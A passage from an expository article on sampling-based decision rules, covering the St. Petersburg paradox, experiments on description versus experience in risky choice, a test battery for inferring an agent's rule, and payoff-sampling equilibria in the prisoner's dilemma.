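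½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

The prizes here are units of utility, as in the modern version of the game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, so it doesn't matter that rich people may care less about extra money. The game's expected utility is infinite, so an expected-utility maximiser would give up any finite amount of utility to play. A planner that averages n simulated plays always gets a finite value, so its valuation is always infinitely too low.

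### The typical valuation

In 1945 the mathematician William Feller found how the average grows with the number of plays. If Sₙ is the total winnings from n plays, then

Sₙ ÷ (n log₂ n) → 1 in probability.

For large n, the ratio is therefore very likely to be close to 1, so the average per play is roughly log₂ n, the number of times 1 must be doubled to reach n. By this formula, the planner values the game at about 10 after 1,024 plays and about 20 after a million.

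The proof sets aside payoffs above a limit b that grows with n. Zhou's *Lecture 15* gives the general theorem. For this game, a suitable limit is b = n log₂ n.

1. A single play pays more than b with probability below 2/b. The chance that any of the n plays does so is therefore below 2n/b = 2/log₂ n, which tends to zero.
2. About log₂ b prizes are no larger than b, and each contributes 1 to the expectation. The mean of the remaining payoffs is therefore about log₂ n + log₂(log₂ n), and the second term becomes negligible next to the first.
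3. The variance of one such payoff is less than 2 + 4 + 8 + … + b, which is below 2b. The average of n payoffs then has a standard deviation below √(2b/n) = √(2 log₂ n), which also becomes small compared with log₂ n.

The convergence is very slow. After a million plays, the bound in the first step is still 10%. Csörgő and Simons (1993), in *On Steinhaus' Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, put the median of the average more precisely at log₂ n plus about 2.6. The planner's median valuation is therefore about 12.6 with 1,024 draws and about 22.5 with a million.

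Doubling the number of draws adds only $1 to the planner's typical valuation. The philosopher Ian Hacking thought few people would pay even $25 to play. A planner would need about 5.5 million draws before it usually valued the game that highly.

### Comparison with a fixed threshold

An agent that ignores every outcome with a probability below 1/n keeps the log₂ n prizes 2, 4, 8 and so on up to n. Each adds 1 to the expected value, so the agent values the game at log₂ n, which is 10 when n is 1,024. Rescaling the remaining probabilities, as naive discounting does, raises this only to 10.01. The planner's effective threshold of 0.69/n keeps the same ten prizes. The fixed threshold and Feller's formula therefore agree in proportional terms.

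The planner's median is higher because most samples include at least one of the prizes that the threshold rule ignores, even though each of those prizes is unlikely to appear. With 1,024 draws, the prize of 2,048 has a 39% chance of appearing and every larger prize has a smaller chance, but the chance that at least one of them appears is 63%. The other 37% of samples contain none of these prizes, as the threshold rule assumes, and their average is about 10.01.

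At any price between 10.01 and about 12.6, the planner therefore usually buys, whereas following the threshold rule would mean refusing. Of the other rules with a threshold of 1/1,024, tail discounting gives the game a value of about 10 and stochastic discounting gives it a value of 12, which is closer to the planner's median.

The difference is larger in individual runs, because one payoff can dominate the average.

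| Sample contains a payoff of at least | Chance with 1,024 plays | That payoff alone adds at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,048 | 63% | 2 |
| 4,096 | 39% | 4 |
| 8,192 | 22% | 8 |
| 16,384 | 12% | 16 |
| 32,768 | 6% | 32 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.2% | 1,024 |

If the game costs 20, the threshold rule always refuses it. The planner accepts it in at least 12% of runs, because a payoff of 16,384 adds 16 to the average and the other plays together almost always add more than 4.

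Even the rough agreement depends on the prizes doubling as their probabilities halve. If the game paid 4^k instead of 2^k, a threshold of 1/1,024 would give a value of about 2,050. But in 22% of samples, a single payoff would push the planner's average above 65,000, about 32 times that value.

### The spread around the typical valuation

Taking more draws doesn't narrow the spread. Berkes, in *Strong approximation and a central limit theorem for St. Petersburg sums*, states the main result, which Anders Martin-Löf proved in 1985. When n is a power of 2, the distribution of

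Sₙ ÷ n − log₂ n

approaches a fixed shape as n grows. With an ordinary gamble, a planner can halve its typical error by taking four times as many draws. Here a planner with a million draws has the same 12% chance as one with 1,024 of a single payoff adding at least 16 to its average. Feller's theorem still holds because the typical value rises while the spread stays the same, so the spread shrinks as a proportion of the total.

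As n grows from one power of 2 to the next, the shape of the distribution changes gradually and then returns to where it began. The game therefore has a continuum of limiting distributions, as Csörgő and Simons explain in a later paper. This hardly matters for the planner's majority choice, because for large n the median exceeds log₂ n by between 2.58 and 2.61.

A planner could also keep all its old draws and add new ones. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the running average as starting low, jumping when a huge payoff arrives, sinking gradually and then jumping again. The ratio in Feller's theorem is likely to be near 1 at any given late stage, but it never settles there. The chance that play n pays more than 100 × n log₂ n is roughly 1/(100 × n log₂ n). These chances sum to infinity over all n, so such payoffs keep occurring for ever, and each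 one raises the average above 100 × log₂ n.

The instability comes from the largest payoff. Gut and Martin-Löf (2014) report in *A Maxtrimmed St. Petersburg Game* that Csörgő and Simons proved in 1996 that the ratio settles at 1 if one removes the largest payoff from the total. A planner that left out its best draw would therefore get a much steadier valuation, but it would discard the payoff that contributes most to the average.

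### Objections to Feller's fair price

Feller called n log₂ n a "fair" price for n games because the total winnings are likely to be close to it in proportion. He thought this left little mystery in the paradox for the modern student. But the price per game depends on how many games the player buys, and a single game is priced at zero, since log₂ 1 = 0. Two games would cost 2 in total but pay at least 4. In *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, a survey with new experiments, Neugebauer (2010) concludes that the formula doesn't apply to a single game.

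The theorem doesn't determine a unique price for many games either. Neugebauer mentions replacing log₂ n with log₂(n log₂ n). The ratio of the two tends to 1 as n grows, so both satisfy the theorem, but for 1,024 games the price per game is 10 under the first and 13.3 under the second.

Csörgő and Simons object that Feller's price is a poor deal for the seller. For large n, the winnings fall below that price only about 20.7% of the time, so the buyer usually gains. The seller could charge the median instead, which would give both sides an equal chance of gaining. But the seller's gain could never exceed the price, while the buyer's winnings would have no upper limit.

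Hugo Steinhaus proposed another solution in 1949. He constructed a fixed sequence of entry fees, 2, 4, 2, 8, 2, 4, 2, 16 and so on, in which each prize appears as often as it should in the long run. The player pays the next fee in the sequence before each game. The first 1,024 fees, which include one of 2,048, average exactly 12. A planner that used these fees as its sample would value the game at 12 every time. This would remove the randomness, but the valuation would still grow by 1 each time the budget doubled.

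### Buffon's 2,048 games

Buffon tested the game by having a child play it 2,048 times. His prizes, like those in the experiments below, started at 1 instead of 2, so the values are half as large as before. The games paid just over 10,000 coins, or 4.9 per game, and Buffon concluded that about five coins was a fair price. A sampling planner with a budget of 2,048 would value the game the same way.

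Buffon had also calculated that if half the games end on the first toss, a quarter on the second and so on, 2,048 games pay 11,265 coins, or 5.5 each. This is the same as Feller's formula for the halved prizes, which came more than 160 years later. Buffon's own cut-off for the game, which ignores prizes with a probability below 1/1,024, gives a value of 5. His experiment therefore seemed to confirm his rule.

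The close match was partly luck. None of Buffon's games lasted more than nine tosses, although about four in 2,048 should, and the chance of having none is only about 2%. Csörgő and Simons put the median result for 2,048 games at about 6.8 coins per game. Neugebauer reports that Tolman and Foster repeated Buffon's experiment 1,000 times on a computer in 1981 and got a median of 6.8 and a mean of 9.8. The mean was higher because a few runs contained enormous payoffs.

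### Experiments on what people bid

Hayden and Platt (2009), in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, asked people to bid for the game. A week in advance, they gave 20 Duke University students $5 or $10 so that the money would feel like their own. Each student named a maximum price, and those who bid more than a randomly drawn price paid the drawn price and played for real. The median bid was $1.75. Another 220 people made hypothetical bids, with a median of $1.50.

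Hayden and Platt also changed the game in three ways:

- They stopped it after 3, 5, 8, 10 or 15 tosses, which varied its expected value from $2.50 to $8.50. The median bids were all $1.50 or $2, with no significant differences.
- They changed the smallest prize, using values from one cent to $4. Bids changed roughly in proportion.
- They offered 10, 100 or 1,000 games together. The bid per game rose with the number of games.

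Hayden and Platt suggest that people use a *median heuristic*, valuing the game by its median payoff instead of its mean. For one game, the median lies between $1 and $2. Capping the game doesn't change this median, and multiplying the prizes multiplies it by the same factor. For a series of games, the median of the average payoff is about $3 per game for 10 games, $4.60 for 100 and $6.30 for 1,000. People's bids followed this pattern but were higher than the medians for 100 and 1,000 games. The game's expected value is infinite, because its terms are all positive and their sum is infinite in any order, so Hayden and Platt's claim that it is undefined is too strong.

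The results also fit a planner that draws once per option, because whether it usually chooses the game over a sure price depends on the same median. Such a planner would value the game at $1 half the time, $2 a quarter of the time and more than $2 a quarter of the time. Of the 220 hypothetical bids, 49% were $1 or less, 20% were exactly $2 and 25% were higher. But 18% were below $1, which no sample average could produce because the game always pays at least $1. The higher bids for repeated games would also fit only if the planner simulated a whole series of games in each draw.

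Hayden and Platt collected 254 comments in which participants explained their bids. In 13 of them, participants described simulating the game. One person had tossed a pocket coin a few times and bid $2. In 105 comments, participants referred to the chances of particular outcomes, which Hayden and Platt count as support for the median heuristic.

Neugebauer looked for the probability below which prizes stop affecting bids. In three experiments, he gave different groups games with different maximum prizes.

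| Setting | Maximum prize | Median bid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auction with students' own money, Hanover | €250; none stated; €1,000; €10,000 | €1.50; €1.85; €2.01; €2.00 |
| Face-to-face survey, Hanover (361 people) | €10; €16; €32; €50; €100; €1,000 | €1; €2; €3; €3; €3; €3 |
| Auction, Granada (about 230 students) | €16; €32; €64; €128; €1,024 | €1.10; €1.58; €1.50; €1.94; €2.00 |

In both auctions, the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid and played for real. In the survey, people stated the most they would pay and then had a chance to buy the game for €5. Only 19 of the 99 who had named €5 or more bought it, which suggests the survey figures are too high.

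Raising the maximum from €16 to €32 increased bids in the survey and in Granada, but raising it further made no significant difference. Neugebauer concludes that people behave as if they ignore probabilities below 1/32, much as Nicolaus Bernoulli had proposed. He calculates at most a 1.4% chance that the tests would all have missed even a small effect. This figure is too optimistic because he multiplies the error rates of tests that share a comparison group and are therefore not independent.

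A threshold between 1/64 and 1/32 corresponds to a planner with about 22 to 44 draws. But such a planner would typically value the uncapped game at €3.50 to €4, roughly twice the median bids in the auctions. The size of the bids suggests only one or two draws, and a planner with so few would hardly react when the maximum rises from €16 to €32. Plain sampling with a single budget therefore doesn't explain both the threshold and the size of the bids. Neglecting small probabilities doesn't fully explain the low bids either, since the game with a €32 maximum has an expected value of €3.50 and the Granada students bid €1.58. Neugebauer allows that the declining value of extra money may account for some of the difference.

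In *A Resource-Rational Process-Level Account of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nobandegani, Castanheira and colleagues (2019) simulate bidders who each draw one payoff by utility-weighted sampling, which makes large payoffs come up more often than their true probabilities imply. The utility of x dollars is x^0.35, so a prize 1,000 times as large has only about 11 times the utility. With 1,000 simulated bidders, the model reproduces the weak effect of capping the game, the higher bids for repeated games and the tendency to bid less than twice the smallest prize, and its bids rise with the smallest prize. Nobandegani and Shultz (2020) defend the same account in a journal article with almost the same title.

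They reject the idea that people ignore small probabilities, because other research finds that people overestimate the chances of extreme events. They also consider the median heuristic too specific to this game. In their own model, the correction for oversampling large payoffs cancels out when there is only one draw. This leaves only the utility of the payoff drawn, which the simulation appears to use as a bid in dollars. When the smallest prize is $10, the average simulated bid is below $4.50, although the player can't win less than $10. Converting utilities back into dollars would fix this problem and give a median bid of about $2 for the standard game, but the average bid would then rise steeply with the maximum prize.

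Repeated bids from the same person would help distinguish the median heuristic from one-draw sampling. The heuristic predicts the same bid each time, while a planner that takes one new, unweighted draw for each bid would repeat its bid only a third of the time. Neugebauer has a little evidence of this kind from ten Hanover students who bid in both the €1,000 and the €10,000 auctions, five of whom changed their bids.

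## Inferring the rule from an agent's choices

Someone who knows how many outcomes a planner samples can predict its choices. An observer often has to work backward from a record of choices, without seeing the samples behind them.

Repeating the same offer helps. With the long-shot ticket, a discounting rule always gives the same answer, while a planner with fresh draws occasionally buys. If one win in the sample is enough to justify the price, the planner buys in a share f = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of trials, so the observer can solve for the budget:

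n = ln(1 − f) ÷ ln(1 − p).

The observer can also change the computing time or the price. More computing time should raise the planner's purchase rate, but it does not change a fixed threshold. Raising the ticket's price from 5 to 200 does not change how often a planner with 100 draws buys it. An expected-utility maximiser with random errors also varies its choices, but it would buy far less often at 200 because that is more than the ticket is worth.

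### Decisions from experience

Psychologists have studied a case in which the samples are visible. In a *decision from experience*, people learn about gambles by drawing from them instead of reading the odds. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Haifa choices between two gambles. Half of the students read the odds. The other half saw two buttons, and each press showed one random outcome. They could press as often as they liked before choosing a gamble to play for real money. In each group, 25 students faced each of the six problems.

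The students who drew outcomes made a median of 15 presses per problem, about seven per button. The share choosing the option with the higher expected value differed between the two groups by an average of 36 percentage points. Offered a 10% chance of 32 points or a sure 3, 48% of the readers took the gamble, compared with 20% of those who drew. Offered an 80% chance of 4 points or a sure 3, 36% of the readers gambled, compared with 88% of those who drew. In both problems, the students who drew chose as if they gave the rarer outcome less weight than the readers did.

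The drawers' samples explain much of this. Eighteen of the 25 drawers never saw the 32. Of the 19 who saw it less than one time in ten, one took the gamble, compared with four of the six who saw it more often. A planner that averaged the same samples would have gambled in almost exactly those six cases. A fixed cut-off applied to the true odds would predict the same choice from everyone. A cut-off applied to the sampled frequencies is harder to rule out. Any outcome that appears in seven draws has a frequency of at least 1/7, so a cut-off below 1/7 would never exclude an outcome that the drawer saw.

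An observer who saw only the choices would underestimate the budget. A 20% rate of gambling on a 10% chance implies about two draws, but the typical student took seven from that button. Seven draws should miss the 32 in 48% of cases, but 72% of the students missed it. Luck may explain part of the difference, and variation between students could explain the rest, because students who take few draws raise the group's miss rate more than those who take many reduce it. A budget inferred from a group's choices therefore tends to be too low.

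The 36-point gap is probably also larger than usual. In the two problems where the rare event was a 20% chance of getting nothing, 49 of 50 students drew that event less often than expected. Random draws should produce this for at most about two-thirds of people who draw at least twice. Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008), in *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice*, repeated the six problems with 44 psychology students in Basel, who took a median of 11 draws. In half of their trials, the rare event never appeared. The gap shrank to 27 points, and the share gambling on the 80% chance of 4 fell from 88% to 62%.

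### How small samples exaggerate differences

A 10% chance of 32 is worth 3.2, only 0.2 more than the sure 3. If seven draws contain no 32, the gamble looks worth nothing and the difference looks 15 times as large. Hertwig and Pleskac (2010), in *Decisions from experience*, show that exaggeration is the general rule. If M_A and M_B are the sample averages of two options, then

E|M_A − M_B| ≥ |EV_A − EV_B|.

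The inequality holds because positive and negative errors cancel when the differences are averaged, but not when their absolute values are averaged. Across 1,000 random pairs of gambles, the true expected values differed by 15.2 on average. The sample averages differed by 23.1 with two draws per gamble and by 17.2 with ten.

Hertwig and Pleskac suggest that people stop drawing early partly because this makes the choice feel easier. They tested 265 students at Michigan State University on 12 problems. Students who drew samples took a median of 12 draws, six per gamble. They rated their choices easier than did students who read descriptions of the gambles, with a median of 2 against 3 on a six-point scale. The two groups' choices differed by 18 points.

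A sampling agent can strongly prefer one option today and the other tomorrow, so the strength of its preference is a poor guide to how much the two options differ.

### The gap across many studies

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined 80 data sets, in which 4,400 people made 45,239 decisions from experience. Another 31,353 decisions came from 2,208 people who read the odds. People who were free to stop sampling at any time took a median of 20 draws, with a median of 14 when one option was a sure sum and 22 when both were risky. In 36% of trials, they missed at least one possible outcome.

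The gap averaged 9.7 points. It was about 20 points when one option was a sure sum and about 7 when both were risky. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* gives similar figures, 22.7 and 7.9, for experiments in which every draw also pays out.

Averaging predicts people's choices well when their samples miss some of the possible outcomes. In those trials, a median of 89% of choices went to the option with the higher sample average. The median fell to 66% when the sample contained every possible outcome, so something other than a plain average must affect many of those choices.

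### Removing the sampling error

Hau and colleagues recount an early dispute over why the students who drew samples seemed to neglect rare events. In 2006 Fox and Hadar argued that the cause was almost entirely sampling error. They used prospect theory, in which people give small probabilities too much weight. When they replaced the true odds with the frequencies each student had seen, the theory predicted 69% of the 2004 choices. Someone can therefore overweight the rare events in their sample and still seem to neglect rare events, because the rarest ones never appeared in it.

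If sampling error alone caused the gap, the gap should disappear when the sampled frequencies match the true probabilities. Wulff and colleagues list attempts to make them match.

| Design | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Readers get the frequencies that a particular drawer saw ("yoking") | 4.8; 10 |
| Higher pay, so that people draw more | 13 |
| Everyone takes a large fixed number of draws, such as 100 | 14.8; 14.8; 19.8 |
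| A large fixed number of draws without replacement, so that frequencies equal the odds | 18.7; 22.7 |
| The computer steers the draws towards the odds | 4.1; 26.1 |
| Only trials whose frequencies happened to match the odds | 3.5 |

The weighted average is 14.8 points, but the designs have side effects. If a drawer never saw the 32, the yoked reader chooses between nothing for certain and 3 for certain. Everyone takes the 3, which shrinks the gap for a trivial reason. Under forced sampling, people no longer decide when to stop. Wulff and colleagues avoided both side effects by searching their data for trials in which the frequencies happened to fall within 10% of the odds. They found 3,681, and a gap remained in five of the six problems with enough trials to analyse.

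Hertwig and Pleskac's experiment also had a yoked group, who read summaries of the samples that others drew. This group allows a rough division of the 18-point gap between the people who drew samples and those who read the true odds. Hertwig and Pleskac describe an 11-point gap between the drawers and the yoked readers, but their choice percentages show that gap between the yoked readers and the people who read the true odds. By those percentages, sampling error accounts for about 11 points, which leaves 7 for the difference between drawing a sample and reading a summary of it.

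Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tried to separate four possible causes of the gap: sampling bias, dislike of unknown odds, the way people receive the information, and memory. They compared versions of a card task that differed in one factor at a time. Only sampling bias produced a significant gap by itself, though a statistical model of the choices suggested that some mixture of the other factors produced a smaller one. In that model, people overweighted rare events even when they learned about them by sampling. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue the opposite, that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error can explain.

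*Recency*, extra weight on the latest draws, could also make people neglect rare events, because those draws seldom include one. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of each sample predicted 75% of the choices and the first half 59%. Results from later studies conflict on whether recency exists, and Wulff and colleagues found it only where people decided for themselves when to stop sampling. If someone stops as soon as a striking outcome appears, that outcome is always at the end of the sample, so late draws can predict the choice even if the person's memory is perfect.

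Missed outcomes can't explain every gap between choices from experience and choices from description. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (Ludvig and Spetch, 2011) used gambles with two equally likely outcomes. People who learned by experience took more risks for gains than for losses, the reverse of the usual pattern for described gambles. Plain sampling doesn't predict this difference between gains and losses. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports a second bias, towards the best and worst outcomes, which is considerably weaker than the neglect of rare outcomes and partly offsets it. A planner that deliberately oversamples extreme outcomes, as in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making*, might show both biases.

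### Small samples from memory

Forcing someone to take 100 draws removes the sampling error only if they use all 100. If they recall just a few of them when they choose, they are still relying on a small sample. This could explain why a gap remains even when the observed frequencies match the odds.

The main rival is a running average that gives more weight to recent payoffs:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × latest payoff.

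Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022), in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, compared the two ideas on data from 246 people. Each person made 100 choices in each of two or three tasks, and after every choice saw what all the options had paid. One task offered:

- a sure 0.6,
- a 97% chance of 1.2, and otherwise a loss of 20,
- a 94% chance of 1.5, and otherwise a loss of 20.

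The three options have expected values of 0.6, 0.56 and 0.21. A planner that recalls k past rounds picks the third option, the worst, whenever those rounds contain none of its losses. The chance of this is 0.94ᵏ, so the planner picks that option more than half the time for any k up to 11. Many participants behaved similarly. With the rest of the task unchanged, lowering the second option's payoff from 1.6 to 1.2, as a tax on risky behaviour might, raised the rate of large losses from 2.6% to 3.8%, because people moved to the third option instead of the safe one.

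Erev, Cohen and Yakobi fitted a memory-sampling model and a running-average model to each person's choices in some tasks, then used them to predict the person's choices in the rest. The memory-sampling model predicted better for 64% of people. The models differ most in their predictions about recency. People chose an option about 16 percentage points more often after a round in which it had paid best. The memory-sampling model predicted about the same increase, while the running-average model predicted 41 points.

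The memory model also has clear failures. People repeated their previous choice about 80% of the time, while the model did so 58% to 71% of the time. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi imagine a button that pays 4 on every fifth round and costs 1 on the others. A person would probably notice the pattern and press the button on round 100, but the model presses it then only 29% of the time.

Earlier research on people, summarised in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), found that they behave for a few rounds after a rare event as if it had become less likely, most strongly about three rounds later. Their sensitivity to the event then rises to a peak after 12 to 15 rounds. Drawing past rounds at random would not produce this pattern. Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015) propose in *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*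 that people look for regularities and rely on past rounds that resemble the present one, which might explain the pattern.

Recent work uses small samples to explain why biases change direction. *Contradictory Deviations From Maximization* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2023) shows that changing only the payoffs can produce six pairs of opposite biases. *Explaining Variation in the Description-Experience Gap* (Heilprin, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 674 people and a reanalysis of 29 studies. In all of them, small samples predicted when experience would make people more or less sensitive to rare events. On this account, a person in effect compares the options' samples to see which is better, and this same habit can look like underweighting, overweighting or neither.

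Two of the 2004 problems illustrate this. In each, the first option is worth 0.8 and the second 0.75. Suppose a planner takes seven separate draws from each option.

| Problem | Planner picks the first | Planner picks the second | 2004 drawers who picked the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% chance of 4, or 25% chance of 3 | 51% | 45% | 44% |
| 2.5% chance of 32, or 25% chance of 3 | 16% | 73% | 12% |

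The remaining runs are ties. An observer who saw only the second problem would conclude that the agent neglects small chances, but the agent's choices in the first problem show almost no sign of this.

### What choices alone cannot settle

Most of these experiments record one choice per person for each problem. If 20% of people gamble on a problem, each person might have a 20% chance of gambling, or 20% of people might always gamble. In group data, fixed rules whose thresholds differ between people can therefore look like sampling. The same difficulty affects bids for the St. Petersburg game.

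Estimates of how much weight people give to rare events don't settle which rule they follow either. Wulff and colleagues counted 12 analyses of decisions from experience that found underweighting and 14 that found overweighting. Two teams reached opposite conclusions from the same data. *Experience and rationality under risk* stresses that a difference in choices need not reflect a difference in these weights, because small samples and recency can also make choices differ.

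The apparent complexity of a rule isn't reliable evidence either. Bonder, Erev and colleagues argue in *The common origin of both oversimplified and overly complex decision rules* that the same process can make people seem to follow rules that are too simple in some settings and too complex in others.

An observer can give a computer program the same choice many times, but a program that keeps one sample will always give the same answer. The observer then has to restart it with new random numbers or test many copies. Otherwise, the observer can't distinguish a stored sample that lacks the winning outcome from a discounting rule.

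### A short test battery

The tests below reuse cases with known answers. The last column assumes that errors are small compared with the larger differences in value and equally likely to favour either option.

| Test | Planner with fresh draws | Discounting rules | Expected utility with random error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ticket with a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000,000, at a price of 5 | Buys in 1% of trials with 100 draws | Never buy, if the threshold is well above 1 in 10,000 | Usually buys |
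| Same ticket, ten times the computing | Buys in 9.5% | No change | Usually buys |
| Same ticket, at a price of 200 | Still 1% with 100 draws | Never buy | Usually refuses |
| The running example against its poorer version, with separate generators | Picks the poorer in about 35% of runs with 50 separate draws | Naive discounting always picks the poorer (3% threshold); tail discounting never does | Usually picks the original |
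| Tickets X and Y, where Y pays a dollar more on 99 of 100 numbers but X stochastically dominates | Picks Y in 60.5% of runs with 50 shared draws | Tail and stochastic discounting always pick X | Picks X slightly more often |
| A 50-50 gamble between gaining $1 and losing $1,000,000, alone and then diluted to a 2% chance | Almost never takes it alone; prefers it diluted in 24% of runs with 50 shared draws | Stochastic discounting refuses it alone and always takes it diluted (2% threshold) | Rarely takes either |

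The first three tests distinguish sampling from the other two explanations, and the price of 200 also rules out a cut-off that varies at random. The fourth distinguishes naive discounting from tail discounting. The fifth can show whether a planner uses the same draws for each option, since separate draws would not make Y the majority choice. The sixth checks whether the planner violates Independence.

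Rare purchases take many trials to detect. If an agent buys 1% of the time, an observer needs about 300 offers for a 95% chance of seeing one purchase. Starting with more likely prizes, each large enough for one sampled win to justify the price, takes fewer trials. A planner with 100 draws would buy almost every time at odds of 1 in 10, 63% of the time at 1 in 100 and 9.5% of the time at 1 in 1,000. A planner with a fixed threshold would instead switch abruptly from always buying to never buying as the odds fell.

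The formula for n should give about the same number of draws at each of the two lower odds. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the agent isn't a plain sampler with a fixed number of draws. It may be changing that number from one offer to the next, or drawing the big prizes more often than their probabilities warrant.

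## When the other players also choose from small samples

In every case so far, the planner's choice did not affect the odds of the outcomes. When an outcome depends on other people who also sample, the odds each person faces depend on what everyone else has chosen. *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1998) gives the example of someone who has just moved to a town and needs a route to work. The newcomer tries each road a few times and then always takes the one that was best on average. From then on, the newcomer is part of the traffic that later newcomers sample.

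In their model, a player tries each action k times, each time against a new opponent drawn at random from the population. The player then adopts the action with the highest average payoff and breaks ties at random. This is a sampling planner with separate draws and a budget of k. Suppose a share α(a) of the population uses action a, and a newcomer ends up choosing it with probability w(a). The population is in a *payoff-sampling equilibrium* if

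w(a) = α(a) for every action a.

Newcomers then choose each action as often as the people they sampled, so the mix stays the same. Sethi (2000), in *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, modeled this as a process over time. People leave at a constant rate and newcomers replace them, so the share choosing action a changes at the rate w(a) − α(a). An equilibrium is unstable if a small disturbance can carry the population away from it.

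### One trial or two in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. The table gives a player's own payoff, with g and l both between 0 and 1.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 1 | −l |
| Defect | 1 + g | 0 |

Defecting pays more whatever the opponent does, by g or by l. Let p be the share of the population that cooperates.

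With one trial per action, cooperating looks better only if its trial meets a cooperator and the trial of defecting meets a defector. The payoffs are then 1 and 0. This happens with probability p(1 − p), so an equilibrium requires

p = p(1 − p), which gives p² = 0.

Universal defection is the only equilibrium. Cooperation declines slowly from any starting point. A population that starts half cooperative still has about 8% cooperators after ten times the average stay.

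With two trials, cooperating averages 1, (1 − l)/2 or −l, depending on whether it meets two cooperators, one or none. Defecting averages 1 + g, (1 + g)/2 or 0. Because g and l are below 1, cooperating wins exactly when its trials meet more cooperators than the trials of defecting do. There are two ways for this to happen:

- Cooperating meets two and defecting meets fewer, with probability p²(1 − p²).
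- Cooperating meets one and defecting meets none, with probability 2p(1 − p) × (1 − p)².

An equilibrium therefore requires

p = p²(1 − p²) + 2p(1 − p)³.

Universal defection, p = 0, still satisfies this. Dividing by p and rearranging gives 3p³ − 6p² + 5p − 1 = 0, whose only real solution is p ≈ 0.282.

Defection is now unstable. If one person in 1,000 cooperates, a newcomer who tries cooperating twice meets a cooperator in about 2 of 1,000 cases, and one meeting is enough to make cooperating look better. Newcomers therefore cooperate about twice as often as the existing population, and cooperation spreads until it reaches 28.2%. Above that level, newcomers cooperate less often than the existing population. When g equals l, the average payoff equals p, the share of people who cooperate, so adding the second trial raises the average payoff from 0 to 0.28, although every cooperator would earn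 more by defecting.

This result depends on newcomers testing each action on a separate draw of opponents. A newcomer who tested both actions on the same opponents would always defect, because defecting does better against each of them. Newcomers would also always defect under a related procedure in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023), where they observe what k opponents do and choose the best reply to that sample.

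### Adding more trials

Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2020), in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculated the stable level of cooperation for larger samples.

| Trials per action | Effective threshold | Stable share of cooperators | Holds if g and l are both below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | no limit |
| 2 | 29% | 28.2% | 1 |
| 3 | 21% | 33.2% | 1/2 |
| 10 | 6.7% | 41.0% | 1/9 |
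| 100 | 0.69% | 47.2% | 1/99 |

The limits in the last column matter because one meeting with a cooperator has to outweigh k − 1 meetings with defectors, which requires 1 − (k − 1)l > 0, or l < 1/(k − 1). If l is larger, a newcomer has to meet cooperators at least twice, which almost never happens when cooperators are rare, so defection is stable.

Adding one trial per action can raise or lower cooperation across a whole population. Suppose l is 0.75 and g is below 1. With one trial per action, everyone ends up defecting. With two, 28% cooperate. The final version of *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (2021) shows that with three, everyone defects again.

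With more than three trials, the final version doesn't establish what happens once g or l exceeds its limit. Cooperation can survive, as it does when g and l are both 0.1 and ten trials lead to 41% cooperation. With 12 trials and the same values, a player cooperates only if it meets at least two more cooperators when trying cooperation than when trying defection. A direct calculation shows that cooperation dies out if it starts below about 2.3% of the population, but settles near 23% if it starts above that.

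No fixed cut-off on probabilities reproduces this pattern. Both actions give a better payoff with probability p and a worse one with probability 1 − p, and defecting has the higher payoff in each case. Naive discounting deletes the same case from both actions or deletes neither, so defecting ranks higher at any threshold up to one half. Defecting also ranks higher under tail discounting, stochastic discounting and the median rule. The planner itself defects in most runs, because the stable share of cooperators is always below one half. But the runs in which it cooperates change the odds for everyone who samples later, so a rule that predicts only the majority choice does not predict the outcome.

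Expected utility with random error predicts some cooperation. In its usual form, *quantal response equilibrium*, players choose each action with probability proportional to e^(λ × expected payoff), and a higher λ means fewer errors. When g equals l, the cooperating share is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(λg)). The share falls steadily from 50% towards zero as errors become rarer, so it can't start at zero, rise to 28% and return to zero.

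Arigapudi and colleagues cite laboratory evidence from Mengel's 2018 analysis of 29 experimental sessions in which people played the prisoner's dilemma with strangers. On average, 37% cooperated. Cooperation fell as l rose but didn't depend on g, which fits sampling better than quantal response. The 37% average fits sampling less well than Arigapudi and colleagues suggest. The median l was 1, so at least half of the sessions had an l of 1 or more, where sampling with two or three trials predicts no cooperation (for two trials and an l of exactly 1, this assumes that players break ties at random).

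As the number of trials grows without limit, payoff-sampling equilibria can only approach Nash equilibria, in which nobody could gain by changing only their own action. More trials can lower the average payoff. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's games, both actions yield 0 if the opponent plays "top". If the opponent plays "bottom", top yields 2 and bottom yields 1. With one trial, 59% of players choose top and the average payoff is 0.66. As the number of trials grows, nearly everyone chooses top and the average payoff falls towards zero.

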